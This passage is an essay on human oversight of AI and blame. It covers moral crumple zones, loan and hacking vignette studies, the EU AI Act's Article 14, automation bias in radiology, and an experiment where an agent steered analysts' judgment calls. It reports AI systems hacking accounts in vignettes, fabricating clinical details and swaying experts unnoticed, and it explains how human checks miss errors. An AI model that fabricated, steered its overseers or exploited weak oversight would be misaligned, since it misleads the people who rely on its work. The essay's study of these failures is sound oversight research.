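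The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried that the human operator of an automated system would be blamed for failures they had little control over. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared the operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. As a *moral crumple zone*, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

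One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, a mistake that the display's designers had made easy to make.

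Matthias and Elish predict opposite errors. In Matthias's responsibility gap, too little blame reaches the people involved, so the customer with the wrong bill finds nobody who will answer for it. Elish's moral crumple zone puts too much blame on one person, such as the bookkeeper who gets a warning for an error she could hardly have found. The remedies also conflict, because naming one person to answer for the agent's work closes the gap but creates a crumple zone if that person has no real control.

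In the same case, the software company may avoid responsibility because it could not foresee the error, while the bookkeeper is blamed because her name is on the approval.

### Sharing blame with an AI colleague

Matthias and Elish argued from concepts and cases. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026), by Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, tested how people divide responsibility in four online experiments with 1,801 participants. In each experiment, a team of two processed loan applications at a bank, and an internal investigation found that the team had made a mistake. The story did not say which member had caused it. For some participants the team consisted of two humans, for others of a human and an AI system. Participants divided responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher number meant more for the human they were judging.

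| Experiment | Whom participants judged | People | Extra responsibility when the partner was an AI | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discriminatory lending | Themselves | 302 | 7 points | 0.24 |
| 2. Falsified finances or wrong file numbers | An employee | 602 | 11 to 14 points | 0.60 to 0.71 |
| 3. Loans that clients could not afford | Themselves | 296 | 10 points | 0.52 |
| 4. Discriminatory lending | Themselves or an employee | 601 | 9 to 10 points | 0.40 to 0.46 |

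The effect size *d* is the difference divided by the typical spread of the answers, and psychologists conventionally treat 0.2 as small and 0.5 as medium. In all four experiments, participants assigned the human more responsibility when the partner was an AI, even when they were judging themselves and could easily have blamed the AI. The amount of harm the mistake caused made no significant difference.

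Nyilasy and colleagues explain this through *perceived autonomy*, arguing that people see an AI as a tool constrained by limits others have set, and so assume that the human had the real choice. In the second experiment, having an AI partner raised the human's share of responsibility by about 12 points. A statistical analysis attributed about five of those points to differences in perceived autonomy and left the rest unexplained. The third and fourth experiments found no sign that the effect came from a threat to people's self-worth or from the belief that an AI has less of a mind.

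The autonomy explanation is plausible but not firmly established. Participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have justified the blame they had already given by describing the human as freer. An experiment that directly varied the AI's autonomy would provide better evidence.

Blame tilted towards the human in these experiments, but fell well short of the full crumple zone in Elish's argument. In the first experiment, people with an AI partner took 48 points out of 100 for themselves, compared with 41 for people with a human partner, so they still assigned slightly more than half of the blame to the AI. In the other experiments, the human paired with an AI got between 56 and about 65 points, which left at least a third for the machine. The scale also offered no way to blame the bank or the company that supplied the AI, though Elish thinks much of the responsibility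 belongs there.

The researchers did not preregister the experiments (publicly commit to their analysis beforehand), and all the participants were reacting to short stories. Real employees, who could lose their jobs, might defend themselves harder.

### Who chose the action and who carried it out

A month earlier, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reported results that at first seem to contradict these. In the first of five experiments, a user asks an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. The 50 participants put far more blame on the AI (78 out of 100) than on the user (45). They rated each party separately, so blaming one did not require excusing the other.

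The next two experiments varied how much the AI decided and then swapped the roles of human and AI. The numbers are average ratings of blame.

| What happened | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human told the AI to hack accounts, and it did | 87 | 47 |
| The human asked for money, and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI told the human to hack accounts, and the human did | 87 | 57 |
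| The AI asked for money, and the human chose to hack | 94 | 25 |

Ratings of who caused the loss followed much the same pattern. When the instruction left the method open, participants mainly blamed whoever chose the hacking and carried it out, whether human or machine. When the instruction already specified the hacking, they blamed the human more, whether the human gave the order or followed it. An AI that followed such an order received fairly little blame. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people expect a human to be able to refuse.

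Comparing the same role across rows largely removes the conflict with the loan experiments. A human who chose to hack got 94 points, and an AI that did so got 74. For giving the order to hack, the human got 87 and the AI 57. In every role, the human got 20 to 40 points more than the AI. Participants in the loan experiments showed a similar preference for blaming the human. They had only the roles to go by, because they weren't told who had made the mistake, whereas Carro and Lagnado spelled out who did what. The comparison across rows is slightly weaker than it looks, because the people who judged the swapped roles were recruited separately.

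Blame also depends on who else appears in the story. In the fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer, who had either ignored the results of safety tests or not run them. Participants saw the developer as a major cause and gave the user lower ratings, especially when the AI had chosen the method, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. In the fifth, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, blame for the user fell from 50 points to 28, although the user had done the same thing. An account of the bookkeeper's error that leaves out the software company may therefore make her look worse, even if every statement in it is true.

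### Blame as systems seem more autonomous

Neither study tested how blame for supervisors changes as their agents become more capable, so the predictions here are inferred from the two together. As an agent seems more autonomous, people will probably shift some blame from its user to the agent, mostly when the agent starts to choose its own methods. In the hacking experiments, that step cut blame for the user from 87 points to 50, and letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no further difference. People will probably still blame the user to some extent, since a user who had only asked the AI to make money still received 50 points.

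The loan experiments suggest a smaller shift in the same direction. If the autonomy explanation is right, making the AI seem as autonomous as a colleague would remove about five of the 12 extra points.

If blame moves this way, part of it will fall on a system that cannot apologise, pay compensation or lose its job. This is close to Matthias's gap, except that people would be blaming the machine rather than finding nobody to blame. The shift could also weaken supervision, because overseers who feel less responsible are probably less willing to intervene. The bookkeeper might feel least answerable for the agent whose choices most need checking, even though her employer and the law may still treat the invoices as her task.

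Requiring approval could instead increase the user's share of the blame. The person who approves the invoices performs the last act before the harm, and neither study included such a person. If observers treat her as the one who carried out the action, her share should rise again. An agent that asks permission for every small step also seems less autonomous than it is, so it could draw blame towards its user without giving her any more control over choices such as the merge rule. A developer who adds many approval prompts might, intentionally or not, be building a moral crumple zone. Researchers could test this by telling the same story with and without a final approval, and with an agent that asks permission often or rarely.

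### What Article 14 asks of a person

The European Union's AI Act deals more with oversight than with blame. Its human oversight rules apply to *high-risk* systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, these include tools that score exams, sort job applications or help decide who gets a loan or a public service. An agent that prepares invoices for other businesses is not on that list. The bookkeeper's employer has only a general duty to support its staff's knowledge of AI. Before legislators softened this duty in 2026, the employer had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI.

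The law, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and it lists five things the overseer must be able to do. A guide from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), illustrates them with an invented system that proposes how much aid a family should receive. Suppose a caseworker using such a system must decide 60 applications in a seven-hour day, which leaves seven minutes for each.

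The caseworker must first be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. She needs to know more than its average accuracy, because it may be accurate for most families but inaccurate for those with irregular incomes. Some anomalies can be found only by comparing many cases. For example, if an update makes the system propose slightly too little for large families, each proposal may look reasonable on its own. AESIA recommends showing staff how accurate the predictions have been and how consistently the system treats similar families. The caseworker would still need time away from the 60 applications to study these figures.

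The next ability is to remain aware of *automation bias*, the law's term for relying on the output automatically or too much. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises it as overtrust. But awareness of overtrust won't help a caseworker who distrusts a proposal and accepts it because 20 families are waiting. Knowing what to look for doesn't guarantee attention either. The observers in Norman Mackworth's experiments knew their task and still missed more signals as the watch went on. AESIA therefore suggests training and a "forced error" mode, which makes deliberate mistakes in a test environment to see whether staff notice them. This at least measures behaviour, although staff who know they are being tested will probably look harder than usual.

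The caseworker must also be able to interpret the output correctly. A proposal of €400 could mean that the rules entitle the family to €400, or that similar families received that much in the past. AESIA recommends explaining what would change the result, for example the income at which the system would have approved a rejected family. This shows the caseworker how the system reached its answer, but she still has to know the rules and the family's situation to judge whether the answer is right.

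The fourth ability is to decide not to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This requires authority and a workplace where using it is practical. If she can accept a proposal with one click but must spend 20 minutes justifying each rejection in writing, three rejections take up an hour in which she was supposed to decide eight or nine applications. If she overrules the system and is wrong, she may also be the only person to blame, a fear that clinicians report too.

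Finally, she must be able to intervene or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state. Knowing when to press a stop button is harder than providing one, because a single wrong proposal calls for an override and only a fault affecting many families justifies a halt. Families still need their money during a halt, so halting is safe only if enough staff can process the applications by hand. AESIA therefore advises keeping a plan for continuing the service without the system.

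When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person alone would miss 30% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only 9%. The real figure would probably be higher, because two people who compare the same blurred photographs will often make the same mistake.

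The abilities to override and stop mostly make oversight possible. The other three come closer to making it feasible, but Article 14 sets no minimum standard, such as a share of errors that overseers must catch. It also requires that people be "enabled" to do these things only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could supply a clear manual, a good display and a stop button for a system whose overseers still miss most of its errors. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether such a system can be "effectively overseen", as Article 14's first paragraph requires.

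Article 14 addresses the organisations that build and use the system, and does not declare the overseer liable for the system's errors. AESIA's guide assigns responsibility less carefully. One passage places final responsibility with the people of the provider and the organisation using the system, but the explanation of automation bias calls it "inherent to the people who interact with the high-risk system". Elish would recognise the danger in that wording, because a manager could conclude from it that the caseworker answers for every wrong payment, however many applications she had to decide that day.

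### When the duty applies

As of December 2026, no organisation has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply to the high-risk uses listed in the Act from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. The amending law cites delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities as reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

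| Type of high-risk system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, exam scoring and access to public services | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as some medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly after that date |
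| Such older systems, if intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A benefits office that installs a system in 2027 could therefore use it for about three years before Article 14 applies, as long as nobody significantly changes the design. Other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, apply in the meantime.

Organisations that want to prepare have limited official guidance. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), published in May, address the earlier question of which systems count as high-risk. AESIA's guide covers oversight itself, but it is not binding and predates the amendments. It refers to a European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight that was then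 still in development. Standards matter because they turn words such as "effectively" into requirements that engineers can test. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, pressed for more openness about how these standards are developed.

### Does a duty of oversight excuse bad algorithms?

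Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, thinks that rules like these can do harm even if everybody obeys them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and some required human involvement to be meaningful. All of them relied on people being able to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Green reviewed the research and concluded that people mostly cannot. They follow wrong advice and overrule good advice, and giving them explanations does not make them reliable judges of the algorithm.

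Green also argues that ineffective oversight makes flawed algorithms seem acceptable. Suppose a government won't adopt a tool that gets more than 5% of decisions wrong. A vendor offers one that errs in 10% of cases and promises that officials will check every result. If the government assumes that the officials will catch 90% of the errors, it expects a final error rate of 1% and buys the tool. If they catch only 30%, the actual rate is 7%, which is above the government's limit. When the errors come to light, the government and the vendor can blame the officials who were supposed to catch them. Green thus connects weak oversight with the shift of blame that Elish described.

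The evidence on approval prompts and on silent defects in finished work supports his doubts about people's ability to oversee algorithms, though it mostly comes from outside government. It also suggests that how well people do varies a great deal with the task, so it would go too far to say that they can never do it.

### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

A Polish system from before the AI Act illustrates the problem. From 2014, job centres in Poland sorted unemployed people into three profiles by scoring their answers in a computer-based interview and facts such as age and time out of work. The profile determined what kinds of help a person could get, and people in the third profile could get the least. The scoring was simple by today's standards. A clerk could change the result, so oversight was possible in every case.

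The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation, examined the system in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015). Clerks changed the profile in about 0.6% of cases. Possible reasons include lack of time, fear of trouble with superiors and a belief that the computer was objective. In 2018, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal objected that the government had set the rules for profiling by ministerial regulation instead of statute. The government ended profiling in 2019.

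The low override rate does not prove that the clerks were careless. They could have corrected every error if the system was wrong in only 0.6% of cases, but at most 6% of the errors if it was wrong in 10%. A clerk could also influence a profile earlier, by how she recorded an answer, and this would not count as an override. Without an independent check of the profiles, nobody could say whether the clerks were protecting jobseekers. The right to override still allowed the government to describe the profile as a clerk's decision.

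### Proof before deployment

Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all for a given decision before adopting one. If the agency proposed human oversight as a safeguard, it would also have to present evidence that this form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case, and the agency could not use the algorithm without their approval. This shifts the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to show that the clerk can notice the algorithm's errors instead of simply relying on her to do so.

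Some features of the AI Act answer part of his criticism. Article 14 treats oversight as a safeguard against risks that remain after other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy, are met, so a provider cannot offer a human checker in place of an accurate system. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines say that a system can still count as high-risk when a human is involved. That avoids a loophole in laws that restrict only fully automated decisions, which an agency can escape by having somebody click "accept".

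Others would keep human oversight and organise it better. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux assumes that overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. He proposes safeguards that democracies use against fallible officials, such as limited terms, collective decisions and outside scrutiny. This is largely compatible with Green's position, because Green objects to oversight that nobody has shown to work, and better-organised oversight could meet that standard.

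A deeper objection is that human oversight has purposes besides catching errors. Salgado-Criado compares the debate to one in democratic theory about whether a decision is legitimate because the right people made it or because it turned out well. A family that has lost its aid may want a person who listens and can answer for the decision, even if that person finds few of the algorithm's mistakes. This is a good reason to give people access to a responsible official, but it does not justify telling them that the official protects them from errors, which is the claim Green attacks.

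Demanding proof could also delay tools that would help. If officials working alone get 12% of decisions wrong, an algorithm with weak oversight and a 7% error rate is an improvement. Green's rule would allow such a tool, since the agency could present this comparison. But measuring the rates takes time, and small offices may lack the money or expertise. The results can also go out of date when the developer changes the model or staff grow tired of checking.

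The AI Act goes only part of the way towards requiring proof that human oversight works. Article 27 requires public bodies and some other users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using them, and to describe the planned human oversight in that assessment. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announces a questionnaire to help them do this. Describing oversight is much easier than showing that it works, and the Act does not require public approval of the assessment.

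AESIA's forced-error mode comes closer to what Green wants, although the guide only recommends it. Before using the profiling system, the Polish government could have given clerks 200 realistic cases, 20 of them with a wrong profile, under normal time pressure. If the clerks had corrected 15 of the 20 and changed almost none of the 180 correct profiles, the government would have had some evidence that its safeguard worked. If they had corrected only one, it would have known that the right to override gave jobseekers little protection and that it would be unfair to blame a clerk for a wrong profile.

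## Why people accept or contest what the system says

The Polish clerk who corrects a profile and the jobseeker who objects to it are both contesting an output, but only the clerk can change it. The jobseeker has to live with the result and persuade someone else that it is wrong. Similarly, a radiologist can overrule a tool that reads scans, but a patient who thinks the tool misjudged her has to appeal to the radiologist or the hospital.

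### What an objection requires

A person contests a wrong output only if they notice a problem, have grounds for objecting, expect somebody to listen and can accept the consequences of objecting. Suppose a radiologist has an 80% chance of meeting each condition once she has met the ones before it. She would then contest only about 41% of the wrong outputs she sees.

A radiologist notices a problem by comparing the tool's output with her own reading of the scan, which is harder if the tool has already influenced that reading. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer assistance. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they had the assistance. The patient never sees the radiologist's comparison and may not know that software was used in her diagnosis. But if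 her pain gets worse after a scan that supposedly showed nothing, she has reason to doubt the result.

To have grounds, the radiologist needs a reason that a colleague could check, such as the suspicious shadow being a scar from an operation in March. Such reasons are easier to find if she knows what the output depended on, but people seem to underestimate how much this would help. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard summarises an experiment in which participants assessed a loan that an AI had labelled high-risk. The label was possibly due to a two-year gap in the applicant's employment, and participants could pay to find out whether it was. They also learned that the applicant had spent those two years on a full-time professional course. This made the explanation more valuable, because a label based on the gap would probably be too harsh. The researchers concluded that people ask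 for too few explanations because they don't foresee how useful an explanation would be when combined with what they already know. A real applicant would know about the course but may never learn that the gap counted against him.

Contesting an answer also works better when the other party can respond. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) contrasts a disagreement between two clinicians with one between a radiologist and CheXpert, an AI system for chest X-rays. The clinicians can work out what one of them has overlooked or arrive at a diagnosis neither had considered, whereas the radiologist could only choose between her own assessment and CheXpert's. Language models can at least respond to an objection. In a 2026 trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists found that a model called AMIE corrected itself when they asked about something it had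 made up. This is useful only if the model also keeps to its answer when the doctor is wrong, and the cardiologists' observation doesn't show whether it does.

Patients may expect nobody to believe them. Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious optimism*, asked 20 people in the UK about medical AI, 17 of whom identified with at least one minority or marginalised group. Their concerns included discrimination, alienation and epistemic injustice, which in a hospital could mean that staff give too little credit to a patient's account of her illness. As an example, the researchers described DAISY, a prototype for emergency departments. Patients enter their symptoms on a tablet, and a practitioner then approves, amends or rejects the system's preliminary findings. If such a system misunderstands a patient because she is hard of hearing or has an accent, the practitioner may be reviewing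 a false account. The participants described their expectations, so the study can't show how often real appeals succeed.

If the radiologist contests what the system says, she loses time and risks her reputation, mostly for somebody else's benefit. The patient has far more to gain, but she may have to pay for a second opinion, argue in a language she speaks poorly or wait while her illness gets worse. Townsend's participants worried that language, money, disability and lack of technical skill would exclude people from medical AI, and these barriers would probably make an appeal harder too.

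### Why deferring can be reasonable

A legal right to overrule a tool doesn't tell the doctor when to use it. Suppose a scan either shows a fracture or does not. The tool is right in 95% of cases and the doctor in 80%, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, we would expect:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool right** | 76 | 19 |
| **Tool wrong** | 4 | 1 |

The doctor and the tool disagree in 23 of 100 cases, and the tool is right in 19 of those, or about 83%. A doctor who always follows the tool will make five errors in the 100 cases, while one who always keeps to her own view will make 20. If all she knows is that they disagree, deferring to the tool is the better policy, and it needn't be a sign of laziness or automation bias.

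In general, if *a* is the tool's accuracy and *h* the human's, the odds that the tool is right when they disagree are

*a*(1 − *h*) : *h*(1 − *a*)

With these numbers, the odds are 0.19 to 0.04, or nearly five to one. If there are more than two possible answers, both can be wrong but give different answers, which slightly lowers the tool's share of right answers, to as little as 19 in 24, or 79%.

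A disagreement is still useful because it raises the chance that the tool is wrong from 5% to 17%, while agreement lowers it to about 1%. The doctor can also ask a colleague or order another scan instead of simply following or overruling the tool. This may not be worthwhile at a 5% chance of error but may well be at 17%.

Independence is a strong assumption when the doctor and the tool are looking at the same blurred image. Suppose their accuracies stay the same, but both are wrong in four cases out of 100 instead of one. The doctor alone is right in one case and the tool alone in 16, so the tool is right in 94% of disagreements. When they agree, they are wrong about 5% of the time, roughly as often as the tool alone, so agreement is much less reassuring. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in an experiment that radiologists mistakenly treat an AI's predictions as independent of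 their own information. A doctor who does this will trust her own judgment too much when she disagrees with the tool and be too reassured when it agrees with her.

### Where the calculation fails

The 95% is an average, so the tool may be less accurate for a particular patient. Suppose the tool is right in only 60% of patients with metal implants, while the doctor is still right in 80%. Out of 100 such patients, only the tool will be right in 12 and only the doctor in 32, so deferring to the tool would be a mistake in nearly three out of four disagreements. If 5% of all patients have implants, they will account for about 10% of all disagreements between doctor and tool.

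The doctor may also have information the tool lacks. If she knows about the operation in March, she might be right about this shadow 99% of the time. Even if the tool is still right in 95% of such cases, it will be right in only 16% of their disagreements. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, giving radiologists information about the patient that the AI lacked improved their performance, while giving them the AI's predictions did not, on average. But a doctor can feel 99% sure and be right much less often, so a particular fact the tool did not have is a better reason to overrule it than a feeling of certainty.

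Accuracy does not help settle disputes about values. A tool might correctly predict that chemotherapy would give a patient four more months, most of them in hospital, but whether she should want those months is not a matter of prediction. If she refuses the treatment, she is not making an error that a better prediction would correct.

### Doctors who followed wrong advice

Researchers have deliberately given doctors wrong advice to find out whether they can tell when to defer. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* regards an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of the effect. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into the standard categories for reporting how suspicious an image looks. They saw suggested categories that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to establish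 trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Part of the gap between the columns may come from right suggestions helping rather than wrong ones doing harm.

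The inexperienced radiologists departed from about 20% of the right suggestions, and when the suggestion was wrong, they reached the right category about 20% of the time. Their objections were therefore barely more useful than random ones. Someone who copied all of the last 40 suggestions would have got 70% right. If the rates in the table hold for those 40, the inexperienced radiologists got about 62% right and the very experienced about 71%. The tool was wrong 30% of the time in this part of the experiment, far more often than a hospital would probably tolerate, so we can learn little about ordinary practice from these totals.

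*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another simulated study, of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably this means odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold), while wrong advice made the professionals significantly less accurate than they were without AI. The review also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify, and that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often.

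Explanations do not reliably protect people from a model's errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not improve specialists' results. When the model's answers were biased, much of the benefit disappeared, and having the model explain its reasoning did not restore it.

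The cardiologists who worked with AMIE did better. They reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses and, according to the trial, caught most of them. Cardiologists and model together also made fewer errors overall. But many of the fabrications were easy to check against the patient's file. In one, the model had assumed the patient's sex, and in another it mentioned a feature of the heart that was not in the scan report. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment could check the suggestion only against their own reading of the image, which the suggestion had influenced.

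### Doctors who ignored good advice

Other experiments found the opposite problem. The AI that Agarwal and colleagues tested was more accurate than about three quarters of the radiologists, according to an interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. Most of the radiologists would have improved if they had followed it. They moved towards its assessments, but not far enough, and their average accuracy stayed the same. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless doctors can learn to combine the AI's assessments with their own better, it is usually best to leave a case either to the doctor or to the AI.

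An older trial with a language model had a similar result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors who could use the model scored a median of 76% and those who could not scored 74%, a difference that may be due to chance. It also reports that the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have rejected the model's good answers, but others may never have got them, because they had to decide what to ask.

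*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is more accurate than the human alternative. This could easily happen to our doctor, because a tool that is right 95% of the time has a 64% chance of making at least one mistake in its first 20 cases. If she gives up on it after the first mistake, her error rate goes from 5% back to 20%. If the mistake involved a patient with a metal implant, however, she would be right to distrust the tool for other patients with implants.

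The results of Agarwal and colleagues are not direct evidence of algorithm aversion, because radiologists can underweight an AI without having seen it fail. The results do show that underweighting can be a problem as well as deference. Doctors who can't tell good advice from bad can neglect the good as well as follow the bad, and telling them to trust the tool less would then only replace some errors with others.

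### Blamed either way

A doctor who follows a wrong output may have to explain why she did not use her own judgment. If she overrules a correct one, she may have to explain why she ignored a tool that is right 95% of the time. In the fracture example, a doctor makes the fewest errors by following the tool in every disagreement, but the tool is wrong in four of the 23 disagreements. An investigator who looks at one of those four cases will find that the doctor had the right diagnosis and abandoned it because the tool disagreed.

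Fear of blame can also change what she does. Let *w* be the chance that the tool is wrong in this case, *F* the blame for wrongly following it and *O* the blame for wrongly overruling it. If she wants to avoid blame, she should overrule the tool only when

*w* > *O*/(*F* + *O*)

If both mistakes would harm the patient equally, she should overrule the tool whenever *w* is above 50%. But suppose an override would go on record under her name alone, while following the tool would let her share the blame with the hospital that bought it. If that makes *O* three times as large as *F*, she will overrule the tool only when *w* is above 75%, so between 50% and 75% she will follow a tool she believes is probably wrong. If the hospital instead punishes her three times as severely for wrongly following the tool as for wrongly overruling it, she will overrule it whenever *w* is above 25%, even if she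 believes it is probably right.

The hospital therefore strongly influences whether a doctor challenges the tool. It could, for instance, judge a documented override by what she knew at the time instead of by the outcome. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) draws on 40 interviews with 35 people who develop, use, manage or regulate medical AI in England. Its framework treats organisations and their culture as sources of risk alongside the technology. One cultural risk is "performative production", in which an organisation focuses on a narrow public measure of performance that does not reflect safety. An example would be a hospital that judges its radiologists by the number of scans they read per hour, because time spent challenging the tool would lower a doctor's score. The framework suggests why a doctor might need her employer's support to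 object, but the interviews are limited evidence of how many doctors do. Only six of the 35 participants were clinicians, and the interviews took place between 2019 and 2021, before language models were common in hospitals.

### Experts who took the agent's side

The argument for deferring assumes that there is a right answer and that the AI finds it more often. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested what experts do when there is no right answer. They asked 50 professional analysts to study a dataset with Claude Code and recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. The work included four decisions, each with two defensible options. For each decision, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip that the analysts did not know about determined which option the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option.

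On the four analytical decisions, analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Because the agent's preference was random, analysts who ignored it would have matched it about half the time. The result is what we would expect if the agent had settled 72% of the decisions and the analysts had settled the other 28% by themselves. Among analysts who had already taken a side, the agent's preference raised the rate of switching by 53 percentage points.

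The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation, where its preference shifted the analysts' choice by 17 points, which could be due to chance. But the coin flips for the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The researchers had not committed to this exploratory analysis in advance, but it suggests that an expert can keep the final decision and still lose most of her influence over it, much like the bookkeeper who approved the invoices after the agent had chosen the merge rule.

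When the analysts later had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They remembered most of their decisions correctly, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. People who find an argument convincing normally give the argument as their reason, not the person they heard it from, so the analysts weren't necessarily hiding the agent's influence. But they may also have been unaware of it. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which experienced estate agents valued properties after seeing manipulated prices. The prices influenced them as much as they influenced students, but the students admitted it and the estate agents mostly denied it.

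Both options were defensible, so the 86% is not an error rate. The study has only 50 participants, and they might have accepted a respected colleague's suggestions nearly as often. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) presents the study as a test of the assumption that experts who delegate work still make the important decisions themselves. For these analysts, the assumption was mostly false. The result also matters to anyone who wants to appeal such a recommendation. If a town closes a clinic on an analyst's advice, the patients will read a report with her name and her reasons, but it may not include the fact that another coin flip could have produced the opposite advice.

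### Do people object less to systems that seem more capable?

None of these experiments tests this directly, which would require keeping the advice the same and changing only how capable or autonomous the system seems. The mammogram experiment began with ten correct suggestions to make the tool credible, but all the radiologists saw them, so we can't tell how much they contributed to the radiologists' later deference. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that the fluent, confident language of newer models makes people defer more, but reports finding no study that had tested this. The experiment that varied how much approval an agent needed mainly measured privacy concern and trust, not willingness to object.

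Indirect evidence is mixed on whether people defer more to more capable agents. People defer more when outputs are hard to verify, and more capable agents often produce longer and more specialised work. However, students objected more when their agent sent an email without showing them a draft. Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent also interrupted it more often than less experienced users did, even though they gave it more freedom.

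Even a clear drop in objections would be hard to interpret, because people should object less to a better system. If the tool in the fracture example improves from 95% to 99%, it will be right in 96% of its disagreements with the doctor instead of 83%. Cases where she is right and the tool is wrong will fall from four in 100 to fewer than one. She would have good reason to overrule it less often, but she would also get less practice at recognising when she should.

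## Ways of making oversight easier

The bookkeeper's employer could give her fewer things to approve, better evidence, more reasons to pay attention, a different division of work or more practice. Each addresses a different difficulty, but most also give her something new to do. Researchers have tested several of these changes, usually in small experiments, with mixed results.

### Fewer and larger decisions

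Approving 900 emails one by one takes more attention than anyone has. The bookkeeper could instead make a single decision by approving the agent's plan before it starts, when mistakes are still easy to fix.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested two forms of human oversight with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than current ones. The agent planned and carried out six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a repair. Three of its six plans were flawed. About half of the participants could edit the plans, and about half of each resulting group could approve or correct each action as the agent carried it out.

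Letting people edit the agent's plan helped with one flawed plan. The task called for two currency trades, but the plan put both into one step, so the agent left one out. Nobody who had to accept this plan got a correct result, compared with 10 to 13% of those who could edit it. But people also made good plans worse. On a simple alarm-setting task, 89 to 95% of people who could not edit the plan got a correct result, compared with only 75 to 82% of those who could. Across the six tasks, editing slightly lowered the quality of the plans and made the work more mentally demanding. It did not help people judge which plans to trust. At least 79% of those who could not edit trusted each of the flawed plans.

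In one task, the plan for a trip to Japan was sound, but the agent then usually picked an itinerary that did not match the request. Among people who could correct individual actions, 22 to 23% ended up with the right trip, compared with 3 to 6% of those who could not. The bookkeeper's merge rule is also a choice made after planning, so she could have approved a good plan to "remove duplicates" without seeing the rule.

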